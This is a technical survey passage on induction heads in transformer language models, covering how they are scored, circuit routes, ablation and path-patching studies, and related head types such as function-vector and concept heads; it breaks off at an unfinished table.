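GPT-2 small has the parts for such a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* found two strong previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, both in earlier layers than the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Attention scores can't show whether either induction head reads from both of them.

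### How a small model combines the routes

A head can use several routes at once, since its keys and queries can include contributions from more than one. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, 2023) measured how much of the induction heads' effect the minimal two-head circuit accounts for in a two-layer attention-only model. The model had eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, in the second.

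Their method, path patching, tests a list of routes through the network. The researchers run the model on a real text, but feed an unrelated text into every route through the induction heads that isn't on the list. If the list contains everything important, the model's loss on each token should hardly change. They report

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss with only the listed routes intact}}{\text{average change in loss with none of them intact}}$$

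and measured it on 100,000 extracts from web pages, each 300 tokens long. They began with the minimal circuit and added routes in three steps.

| Routes left intact | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Minimal circuit | 28.2% |
| Tokens also reach the induction heads through all the first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 55.2% |
| Head 1.5's keys also use the attended token itself | 73.5% |

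The first addition gave the largest gain, and it mostly concerns how token information reaches the induction heads. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they write a transformed copy of it into the residual stream. The induction heads seem to read this copy as well as the original embedding. The circuit still matches one token and copies the next, but it has more parts than the minimal version.

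This step also gives evidence about whether several previous-token heads contribute. In the minimal version, only the designated previous-token head could supply the keys. The researchers then let all eight first-layer heads pass on the previous token, but not earlier ones. For the keys alone, this raised the share explained only from 53.5% to 55.8%, so the other heads probably contribute little to the tags in this model.

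The second addition supports longer matches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that one first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, and three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments also replace inputs that supposedly don't matter. In those experiments, using the last three tokens raised the recovered loss from 62% to 76%. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable because they measure different things.

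Neither result proves that the heads match longer prefixes. The Redwood post also suggests that extra tokens could help determine which continuations are worth copying. A more specific experiment would change only the second-to-last token and check where the attention went.

The last addition is mostly unrelated to induction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to appear again, whatever came before them. This requires information about the identity of the attended token, which the minimal circuit doesn't use for matching. When they divided the examples by type, the routes in the third row explained about 76% of the effect where induction was useful but only 46% where copying any earlier token was useful.

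These figures come from web text, so they don't show how much of the heads' prefix-matching scores the minimal circuit would explain. The share could well be higher on repeated random tokens, where parroting doesn't help. The method tests whether a set of routes is sufficient, so it can miss redundant ones. If ten identical components determined the output by majority vote, any six would pass the test and the other four would look unimportant.

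### Which route training finds

The experiments in Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal's *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) give some idea of which route a transformer learns when more than one is possible. They designed a task that requires matching and copying but has no vocabulary to memorise. Each "token" is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The last vector, the query, is correlated with one earlier vector, $e_{t_0}$, whose position is random, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector after it:

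$$\text{query} = C\,e_{t_0} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{target} = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \text{noise}$$

where the matrices $C$ and $W$ are fixed for the task. In most experiments, $C$ just scales the vector down, and scaling it down further makes the match harder to find.

The design rules out the main shortcuts. The matching vector and the one after it are independent, so there are no associations between them to learn. All the vectors have the same distribution, so the match differs from the others only in its correlation with the query. The match's position varies, so a head can't find it by attending a fixed distance back.

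The standard model was a two-layer transformer with nine heads per layer and a context of 8 or 16 vectors. A training run of 1,000 steps took about a minute on a single graphics card. In one typical run, no head had a notable score at step 120. By step 200, the loss had dropped sharply, the first layer had previous-token heads, and the second had induction heads.

Gonon and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 layers and in both the Llama 3 and GPT-2 architectures. Some training settings delayed the drop or prevented the model from learning, and one-layer models never solved the task. Every model that solved the task developed both types of head, with the previous-token heads in an earlier layer.

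Their induction score is stricter than the usual one in one respect. They tested the heads on a repeated sequence, but also measured how much attention the query gives to the vector after the match. The distance to that vector varies between examples, so a head that attended a fixed distance back couldn't score well.

The learned circuit also worked on other data. The researchers froze all but the input and output layers of a trained model and retrained those two layers to label handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with arbitrary labels and then one of the two again. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

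The GPT-2 results are the most relevant to which route a model learns. GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so it could have used pointer arithmetic, but previous-token heads still formed every time it learned the task. This suggests that training tends to produce tags rather than pointers, at least in this setting.

However, the evidence for a working two-head circuit consists of scores and attention patterns. Gonon and colleagues usually report the highest score of any head in the model, and they didn't cut the connection between the two heads to test whether the induction head needs it. A model could have both types of head while some of its induction heads find the match in another way. The paper's mathematical analysis can't settle this either, because it assumes a fixed, perfect previous-token head and covers only how the second head learns to use it.

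### Telling the routes apart

Interventions can distinguish circuits that have the same scores. Suppose the model is shown "fig oak tin jam rug" twice and is at the second "oak", where the head normally attends to "tin". The table lists the results predicted from each idealised route, not experimental results.

| Change | One previous-token head | Pointer arithmetic | Two-token match | Several previous-token heads |
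|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the strongest previous-token head | loses "tin" | no change | loses "tin" or weakens | may hardly change |
| Swap the tags at "tin" and "jam" | moves to "jam" | no change | moves to "jam" | moves to "jam" |
| Replace the copied position with that of the first "jam" | no change | moves to "rug" | no change | no change |
| Replace the first "fig" with another token | no change | no change | weakens | no change |

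The first change can't reliably distinguish pointer arithmetic from a circuit with several previous-token heads, because the induction head may keep attending to "tin" in both cases. Swapping the tags distinguishes them, as long as the researcher swaps the output of every head that contributes to the tags.

Removing duplicate-token heads could be a misleading test for pointer arithmetic. In Redwood's two-layer model, these heads help form the queries for ordinary K-composition, so removing them would also damage induction heads that don't use pointers. The third change avoids this problem because it alters only the copied position and leaves the token information alone. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the researcher must first find where in the residual stream the model stores that position.

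Replacing the first "fig" requires no access to the model's internal connections. Researchers could add this step to the standard prefix-matching test by changing the token before the earlier match and recomputing the score.

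## What passing heads do on ordinary text

Repeated random tokens have almost no structure except repetition. Ordinary text also has grammar and meaning, and heads that pass the same two tests can behave quite differently on it.

### Three heads from one large model

Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model. All three count as induction heads by the 2022 definition.

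| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score | Behaviour on meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 | repeats earlier phrases word for word |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 | attends to the matching word in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 | attends to earlier examples of the same type |

On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the literal copying head predicts names such as "Dursley" and the phrase "a small son" by attending to where they appeared before. When the researchers pasted the first few sentences again at the end, the head predicted those too.

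For the translation head, Olsson and colleagues wrote a sentence about a temple in English, then French, then German. As the model processes a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. Its attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in order, jumping where the word order differs. Sometimes the head attends to the right word without directly raising the logit of its translation. They guess that later layers have to process the head's output first.

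This head does copy random tokens, even though its copying score of 0.20 looks low. Depending on which reconstruction of the formula is right, the attended token gets about 43% or 60% of the head's total rise, compared with 4% by chance.

The pattern-matching head's task uses lines of two words and a label. The label depends on the types of the two words:

| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
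| Colour | 2 | 3 |

"June lion" has the label 0 and "blue cherry" has the label 3. At the colon after the two words, the model has to predict the label, which it can do by finding an earlier line of the same type. The head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions across a range of similar problems. At the end of "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" also contains the word "bird".

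Literal matching would probably not reach 65%. Every line contains a colon, so a head that matched only the colon would spread its attention over all the earlier labels and put about 25% on the right type, assuming the four types are equally common. Matching the animal as well wouldn't be enough, because an earlier "lion" line is as likely to start with a colour as with a month, and about half of the attention would go to the wrong label. The vectors the head compares therefore seem to contain information about the categories.

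Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They had no ablations for their large models, so it isn't known whether the model needs the translation head to translate or the pattern-matching head to get the labels right.

### Induction heads and name movers in one circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* traced what several high-scoring heads in GPT-2 small do in ordinary sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". The circuit it identified includes two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, and three "name mover" heads, including 9.6 and 9.9. Variengien points out that these four heads are all in the top 10% of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. All four could pass as induction heads by those scores, but they have different roles in the sentence.

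The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", as they would in the test. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry the induction heads' output to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. The circuit doesn't use that output to predict "went".

At that final position, the name movers are not matching prefixes. The prompt ends in "to", and "the" follows the earlier "to", so a head following the induction rule would attend to "the". Across the study's prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the name that correctly completes the sentence. But they do copy, since when the researchers passed names through their OV circuits, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for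 an average head.

The induction heads' output seems to carry information about where the repeated name appeared before, but hardly any about which name it is. The researchers replaced the outputs of the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had the names in different positions, the model's preference for the right name dropped at least 88% as much as it did when the researchers replaced the outputs of the heads in layers 7 and 8. When the sentences had different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8% as large.

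Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues worked out what this position signal contains in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Three features in layer 5 notably affected the answer, and all three seemed to indicate whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

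They checked this without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". Outputs from prompts with different names and extra filler text preserved 93% of the effect, as long as the repeated name was on the same side of "and". Outputs from prompts that differed only by using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%.

Ordinary induction could produce such a signal. The token after the first "John" is "and" if the prompt starts "When John and Mary", but "went" if it starts "When Mary and John went". A head that attends to this token and copies it would write something different in each case, and later heads could use the difference to identify which name came first. This is only a possible explanation, because Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention layers, not just the induction heads. If it is right, head 5.5 does the same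 thing in the sentence as in the test, and only later heads use its output differently.

### Long and short prefixes

Head 5.1, in the same layer as 5.5, is also an induction head, but it usually needs a longer match. Kissane and colleagues noticed that its main features were active on text where at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. They then measured both heads' attention on random tokens with repeated prefixes of different lengths. With one matching token, 5.5 scored about 0.7 and 5.1 less than 0.3. With two or more, 5.1 also scored over 0.7.

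They found the same difference on real text. They took passages where a long prefix repeated and replaced the second-to-last token of the earlier prefix with a random one, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

The standard test barely detects this difference, but the difference may matter in the sentence about Mary and John. The first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so only one token matches. This could explain why *Interpretability in the Wild* includes head 5.5 in its circuit but doesn't list head 5.1 among the circuit's induction heads.

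Researchers have long wondered why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some of these heads specialise in different prefix lengths.

### Choosing among several earlier matches

Induction heads can also differ in which earlier match they prefer. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at how four of the heads divided their attention:

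- Head 1 attended mostly to the most recent repetition.
- Head 4 attended about equally to all of them.
- Head 6 preferred the first.
- Head 7 also spread its attention over the repetitions, but included the tokens around each match.

The prefix-matching score can't show these preferences because it sums the attention to all earlier matches, so the first three heads would score alike.

Their predictions on ordinary text could still differ. In the *Harry Potter* passage, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" at first and before "Potter" later. At a subsequent "Mrs", a head that attended most to the first match would promote "Dursley", and one that attended most to the latest match would promote whichever name followed it. A head that attended to all the matches equally would promote both names, in proportion to how often each had followed "Mrs".

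Saanum and Schulz also scrambled the tokens in the third repetition, and heads 4 and 7 then almost stopped attending to that repetition. The heads could be matching prefixes longer than one token. Scrambling gives most tokens a different predecessor, so a head that attends only where two tokens in a row match would have few matches in the scrambled copy.

The researchers chose the five heads for their similar attention patterns and studied only attention, so the results don't show whether all five heads copy the tokens they attend to.

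### Copying tokens and copying words

Translation often requires copying a whole word rather than the next token, because a word like "waxwing" may consist of several tokens ("w", "ax" and "wing"). *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that large language models have token induction heads, which copy the next token, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

To find the concept heads, the researchers gave the model random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and the "w". They took a head's output from just before the second "w" and inserted it at the same point in another prompt, whose first half had different tokens. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after the "w". A head that carried information about only the next token would help predict "w" but not "ax". To find token heads, they used random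 tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token.

The two rankings had little overlap in any of the four models, and the two scores were not correlated. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. Before "windowpane", a token head attends to the first piece, "window", and a concept head attends to the last piece, "ane".

Most concept heads would therefore score low on the prefix-matching test. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, some scored up to 0.20 for attention to the next token. The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on a similar measure, so heads that seem to help with translation can have very different prefix-matching scores.

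The researchers then ablated each type of head in Llama-2-7B. Each prompt contained a list of ten words and the start of a second list, which the model had to continue with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the words in the first.

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | still works |
| Copying random tokens | still works | fails |
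| Copying English words | still works | still works |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or by meaning. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but ablating token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

After the researchers ablated 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent list comprehension.

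Another experiment suggests that the concept heads carry meaning separately from language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and it produced the Chinese word for "child".

### Heads that carry the task

Some heads, called function-vector heads, output information about which task to do rather than which word to copy. In few-shot learning, a prompt contains several worked examples, such as words with their antonyms, and then a new case. Function-vector heads write a vector that represents the task, and adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model do the task.

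Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each head, they averaged its output over normal prompts for a task. They then inserted the average into prompts with the same examples but shuffled answers. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

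$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Induction heads and function-vector heads were each defined as the top 2% of heads on the relevant score, and the induction score measured only attention. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. Even so, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

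Whether such a head counts as an induction head therefore depends on the cutoff. A strict cutoff would exclude most function-vector heads, but a group as large as the 300 heads that Bajaj and colleagues ablated could include many of them.

The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads complicates the evidence from ablation. Crosbie and Shutova found that ablating a small share of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. Yin and Steinhardt also saw few-shot accuracy drop when they ablated induction heads. But in models with over a billion parameters, when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

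Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier studies may have attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads that also carry function vectors. This may be true of Crosbie and Shutova's result, but Yin and Steinhardt didn't test it directly. They used different models and mostly natural-language tasks, while Crosbie and Shutova found their largest drops on abstract patterns, where literal matching might matter more.

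Induction heads still matter for predicting ordinary text. On 10,000 extracts from a large text collection, Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better models predicted the 500th token than the 50th. In models with over 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models.

A head's behaviour can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

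Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. Some heads may perform induction early in training and stop once they learn the more useful task-carrying mechanism, but this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. However, heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores are important for few-shot learning, which is hard to explain if few-shot learning depends on the combination.

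*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that the top concept head in each of its two Llama models was also the top function-vector head. As groups, though, the two types of heads have different effects. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from another translation prompt changed only the output language, whereas inserting the outputs of concept heads changed only the word.

### Fallback or one general operation

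Variengien suspects that some heads normally do complicated processing that depends on the richness of natural text, and that they fall back on induction when given random tokens because repetition is the only useful pattern left. If he is right, a passing score may reflect behavior that the head rarely shows on ordinary text.

Olsson and colleagues suggest instead that the heads may do the same thing on random tokens and ordinary text. A head could find an earlier context that resembles the current one and copy what came next. On random tokens, the closest resemblance is an identical token, so the head copies literally. On other text, earlier layers might represent an English word and its French translation in similar ways, and the same operation would then look like translation.

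A fixed set of weights could produce both behaviours. Suppose a head's attention score has one part for identical tokens and another for similar meanings:

$$s = s_{\text{token}} + s_{\text{meaning}}$$

On repeated random tokens, $s_{\text{meaning}}$ is about the same at every position, so $s_{\text{token}}$ determines where the head attends. In a translation, few tokens are identical, so $s_{\text{meaning}}$ matters more. The head would seem to switch tasks even though its computation hadn't changed.

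The name movers fit the fallback hypothesis better. At the final "to", they attend to a name rather than to the token that followed the earlier "to". No earlier part of the sentence resembles "John gave a drink to", so this is hard to describe as copying what came after a similar context.

The pattern-matching head fits the general operation well, since it finds a similar line and attends to the label that followed. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B also fits it well. It is one of the strongest token heads, but it also attends to the ends of words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* suggests that heads like this may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept.

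Heads often have several unrelated functions, which makes the fallback hypothesis more plausible. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. Head 10.2, for example, copies earlier digits and helps complete web addresses. Ablating it harmed both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer. The 90% estimate relies on human judgement about which features are related.

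One way to separate the two hypotheses is to repeat a line exactly in the pattern-matching task. Under the general operation in the equation above, the identical line should get more attention than other lines of the same type, because both its tokens and its meaning match. A head that used literal matching only as a fallback should give it no more attention than other lines of that type, since the categories already provide a useful cue. The sample prompt that Olsson and colleagues show includes "March fish" twice, so the experiment would need little new material.

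Word order provides another test. The English sentence about the temple ends "I've ever seen", and the German version ends "ich je gesehen habe", literally "I ever seen have". After "gesehen" ("seen"), the next German word is "habe" ("have"). A head that found the English equivalent of the current word and moved one token forward would attend to the full stop after "seen", while a head that aligned the two sentences by meaning would attend to the "'ve" in "I've". Olsson and colleagues describe the translation head's attention as jumping where word order differs, which sounds closer to alignment.

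To make a testable prediction, the general-operation hypothesis has to specify which vectors the head compares and how it gets from the match to the token it copies. Supporters could say that the head matches what is needed next, not the word it has just processed. But if any kind of match counts, the hypothesis applies to almost every attention head, because all of them compare queries with keys.

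A third test is to ablate the previous-token heads. If literal copying and translation depend on the same tags from earlier heads, both should get worse. If only literal copying gets worse, the head probably has a separate way to find its target in translation. Results may differ between heads, since high-scoring heads need not all work alike.

### Heads that the tests miss

Some heads depend heavily on earlier text but fail the tests. Variengien reports an experiment on GPT-2 small in which he and his colleagues replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from an unrelated document. Some heads with low induction scores were important for predicting the next token from context. He says it is unclear whether these heads do something like induction that works only on natural text or something else.

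Tests on random tokens can miss a head's behaviour, as a duplicate-token head in the same model shows. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that head 0.10 helps with the sentence about Mary and John by attending from the second "John" to the first. On repeated random tokens, it doesn't stand out as a duplicate-token head. The paper also found that, on web text, the head attends strongly to the current token, and to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name. An induction head that worked only on names would be just as hard to find with random tokens.

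Weak or diffuse attention can also make a head look unimportant. In the same circuit, head 5.8 attends to the token after the first "John" more than to any other token except the start token, but with a weight below 0.1. Head 5.9 attends to that token and to tokens before the name. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls them "fuzzy induction heads" and finds that both contribute to the right answer through later heads. If their attention is as weak on random tokens, they would fail most cutoffs.

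Heads that fail the tests are not induction heads by the 2022 definition, so the tests classify them correctly. But the scores can mislead researchers who use them to find every head that continues patterns in ordinary text. For instance, if researchers ablate only the highest-scoring heads and translation still works, they might conclude that translation doesn't involve any kind of induction. In Llama-2-7B, translation does work without the token heads, because the concept heads can still copy the meanings of the words.

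## What weights and interventions add to the scores

The prefix-matching and copying scores describe a head's attention and output on one kind of input. To learn how the head produces this behavior, researchers can examine its weights or change part of the model and measure the effect.

### Checking copying in the weights

Olsson and colleagues compared both scores with measures computed from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. For copying, they used the eigenvalues of the table that relates attended tokens to output logits:

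$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The eigenvalue ratio divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their sizes:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, 0 if the positive and negative ones balance, and −1 if all are negative. The calculation takes little compute, even though the table $M$ is large. For a head that is 64 dimensions wide, $M$ has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, which are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the 64-by-64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$.

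A head can have a perfect ratio and still fail to copy some tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "fig" and "oak", and a head has these made-up effects:

| | Head attends to "fig" | Head attends to "oak" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of "fig" | 5 | 3 |
| Change in the logit of "oak" | −3 | −1 |

Both eigenvalues are 2, so the ratio is 1. But the head promotes "fig" whichever token it attends to. The copying score would show this, because it would be 1 for "fig" and −1 for "oak".

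The eigenvalue ratio covers the whole vocabulary, while the copying score depends on a few random samples of 25 tokens. However, the ratio assumes that the head's input is raw token embeddings, so it may be unreliable for a head deep in a large model.

### Checking prefix matching in the weights

For prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues used the trace of the QK term that runs through previous-token heads. The trace of a table is the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are the entries where the current token and the tag are the same:

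$$\text{trace} = \sum_t e_t^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, e_t$$

Each term in the trace measures how well the query for token $t$ matches the tag "preceded by $t$". A large trace suggests that the head matches identical tokens, as long as the off-diagonal entries are smaller. If every entry in the table were 5, the trace would be large, but the head would have no preference for identical tokens.

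In small attention-only models, the QK and OV measures correlated with the prefix-matching and copying scores, respectively. Heads that behaved like induction heads on random tokens therefore also tended to have the weights of the two-head circuit. The QK result is more informative because it concerns a particular route by which the head attends to the target, while the OV result shows only that the head copies.

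The trace would miss a head that uses Q-composition. In pointer arithmetic, for example, the match comes from a different term:

$$\left(W_{OV}^{\text{dup}}\, p_m\right)^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, p_j$$

where $p_m$ is the position embedding of the current token's earlier occurrence, $p_j$ is that of the position the head might attend to, and $W_{OV}^{\text{dup}}$ belongs to the head that copied $p_m$. None of this appears in the trace. The head could have a prefix-matching score near 1 and a trace near zero, so a low trace shows only that a head doesn't match through previous-token tags.

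The correlation was also more likely to appear in the small models, because they can't use pointer arithmetic. The result shows that heads use tags when the main alternative is missing, but it doesn't show what they do in GPT-2, where both methods are possible. In most large models, the trace also omits anything that reaches the head through an MLP.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives some weight-based evidence from models with MLPs. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, heads that attend to the token induction predicts had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This supports the tag route as the usual one in Pythia. But the comparison is between groups of heads, so some individual heads could be exceptions, and strong composition doesn't guarantee that a head matches identical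 tokens.

### What each intervention tests

Interventions change something inside the model while it runs. Researchers have used three main kinds on induction heads:

| Method | What researchers change | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | a head's output | the model uses the head |
| Path patching | the input to every route that isn't on a list | the listed routes are enough |
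| Causal scrubbing | every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant | the hypothesis leaves out little that matters |

In an ablation, researchers may replace a head's output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on another text. Each method shows that a head is used, but not how it works. Suppose two heads both promote "tin" after the second "oak", one by matching tags and the other by using a copied position. If they raise the logit by the same amount, removing either one lowers it by the same amount.

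### Ablating heads with high scores

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, so ablating a head that helped equally at both positions wouldn't change the difference.

Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues consider this strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models. For small models with MLPs, they rate the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong, but the evidence that the heads produce most of it as only medium.

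Crosbie and Shutova ablated heads in larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They selected the top 1% or 3% of heads by prefix-matching score, about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B, and replaced each head's output with its average over 500 long passages of English. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, because removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others.

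The main tasks were to sort letter strings or word pairs into two classes with meaningless labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy, in percent, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | Intact model | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, such as "XHXH" | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
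| Recursion, such as "VDDD" | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding, such as "XBVBX" | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, such as "fig panda" | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

On the letter tasks, ablating only the top 1% of heads removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, while ablating random heads had a much smaller effect. Crosbie and Shutova report large drops in both models. On ordinary language tasks, the ablation brought accuracy with examples close to accuracy without them.

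These results show that the model needs some of the high-scoring heads for these tasks, but those heads may contribute through something other than induction. A head can have several functions, and some of the ablated heads may also carry function vectors.

Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran a more specific test, called attention knockout. They left the heads in place but prevented each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. The heads could still attend elsewhere. With the top 3% of heads and ten examples, this gave the following drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

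| Task | Heads ablated | Only induction attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 39.8 | 32.6 |
| Recursion | 38.6 | 32.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 29.7 | 28.1 |
| Word pairs | 30.0 | 17.2 |

Most of the heads' contribution to the letter tasks seems to depend on induction attention. On the word pairs, blocking that attention accounts for a little over half of the drop, so the heads probably contribute in other ways too.

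Attention knockout reveals more about a head than ablation does, because it shows which of the positions the head attends to matter to the model's output. It doesn't show how the head finds those positions. A head that matches tags and a head that follows pointers would both lose their target if researchers blocked attention to it.

### Ablating the wrong thing

An ablation is informative only if the code removes the right head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing implementation and found that it did not remove the right head.

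Each attention layer in GPT-2 small concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies the combined vector by $W_O$. To remove a head, the code should set that head's part of the vector to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code zeroed a section of the same size after the multiplication, when every entry already mixed the outputs of all 12 heads.

For instance, suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 2 and 3, and $W_O$ turns them into their sum and difference, (5, −1). Removing the first head should leave (3, −3). Zeroing the first entry after multiplying by $W_O$ leaves (0, −1), which neither head would produce on its own.

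Huang compared the two methods on a simple copying task. Each prompt had four random words and a full stop, followed by the first three words again, and the model had to produce the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much the ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

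This compares a correct method with a buggy one, so it doesn't show that valid ablation methods disagree. But the mistake is easy to make, and the faulty code runs normally and produces a plausible ranking.

The top five heads in the correct ranking are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Surprisingly, none of them is one of the induction heads that other researchers have identified in GPT-2 small, such as 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9. On prompts that Huang hadn't used to choose the heads, ablating one of the five still cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for random heads and about 5% for random heads from the same layers.

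Looking for large ablation effects on an induction task is a poor way to find induction heads. Removing a first-layer head can do a lot of damage because many later components use its output, and removing a single induction head may do little if others can take over. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads compute induction, and there was little sign that they matter especially for copying. Their effect was larger on copying than on arithmetic, but in a bigger run with 500 examples, 27% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference.

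Huang used log-probability because accuracy can hide an effect. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. On the arithmetic task, the intact model got none right, so accuracy could not fall.

The same problem may affect Crosbie and Shutova's word pairs. With ten examples, the intact model scored 99.4%, and ablating the top 1% of heads seemed almost harmless. With five examples, the intact model scored 83.1%, and the same ablation lowered its score by 11 points.

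### Testing an explanation with causal scrubbing

Unlike ablation, which tests a component, causal scrubbing tests an explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a mechanism as a claim about which activations researchers can replace without affecting the model's behaviour. To test the hypothesis, they replace all of those activations with ones from other inputs and check whether the behaviour persists.

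The post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to two heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The researchers chose the heads by looking at their attention patterns, without using the two scores. They measured the model's loss on web text, at tokens where induction is usually helpful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When they fed the two heads an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The quality of a hypothesis is the share of this increase that it avoids:

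$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The first hypothesis was the textbook circuit, in which the queries depend only on the current token's embedding, the keys only on the previous-token head, and the values only on the attended token's embedding. This hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised it five times. The table shows the percentage of the loss recovered when they tested the queries, keys and values separately and then together.

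| What the hypothesis keeps | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
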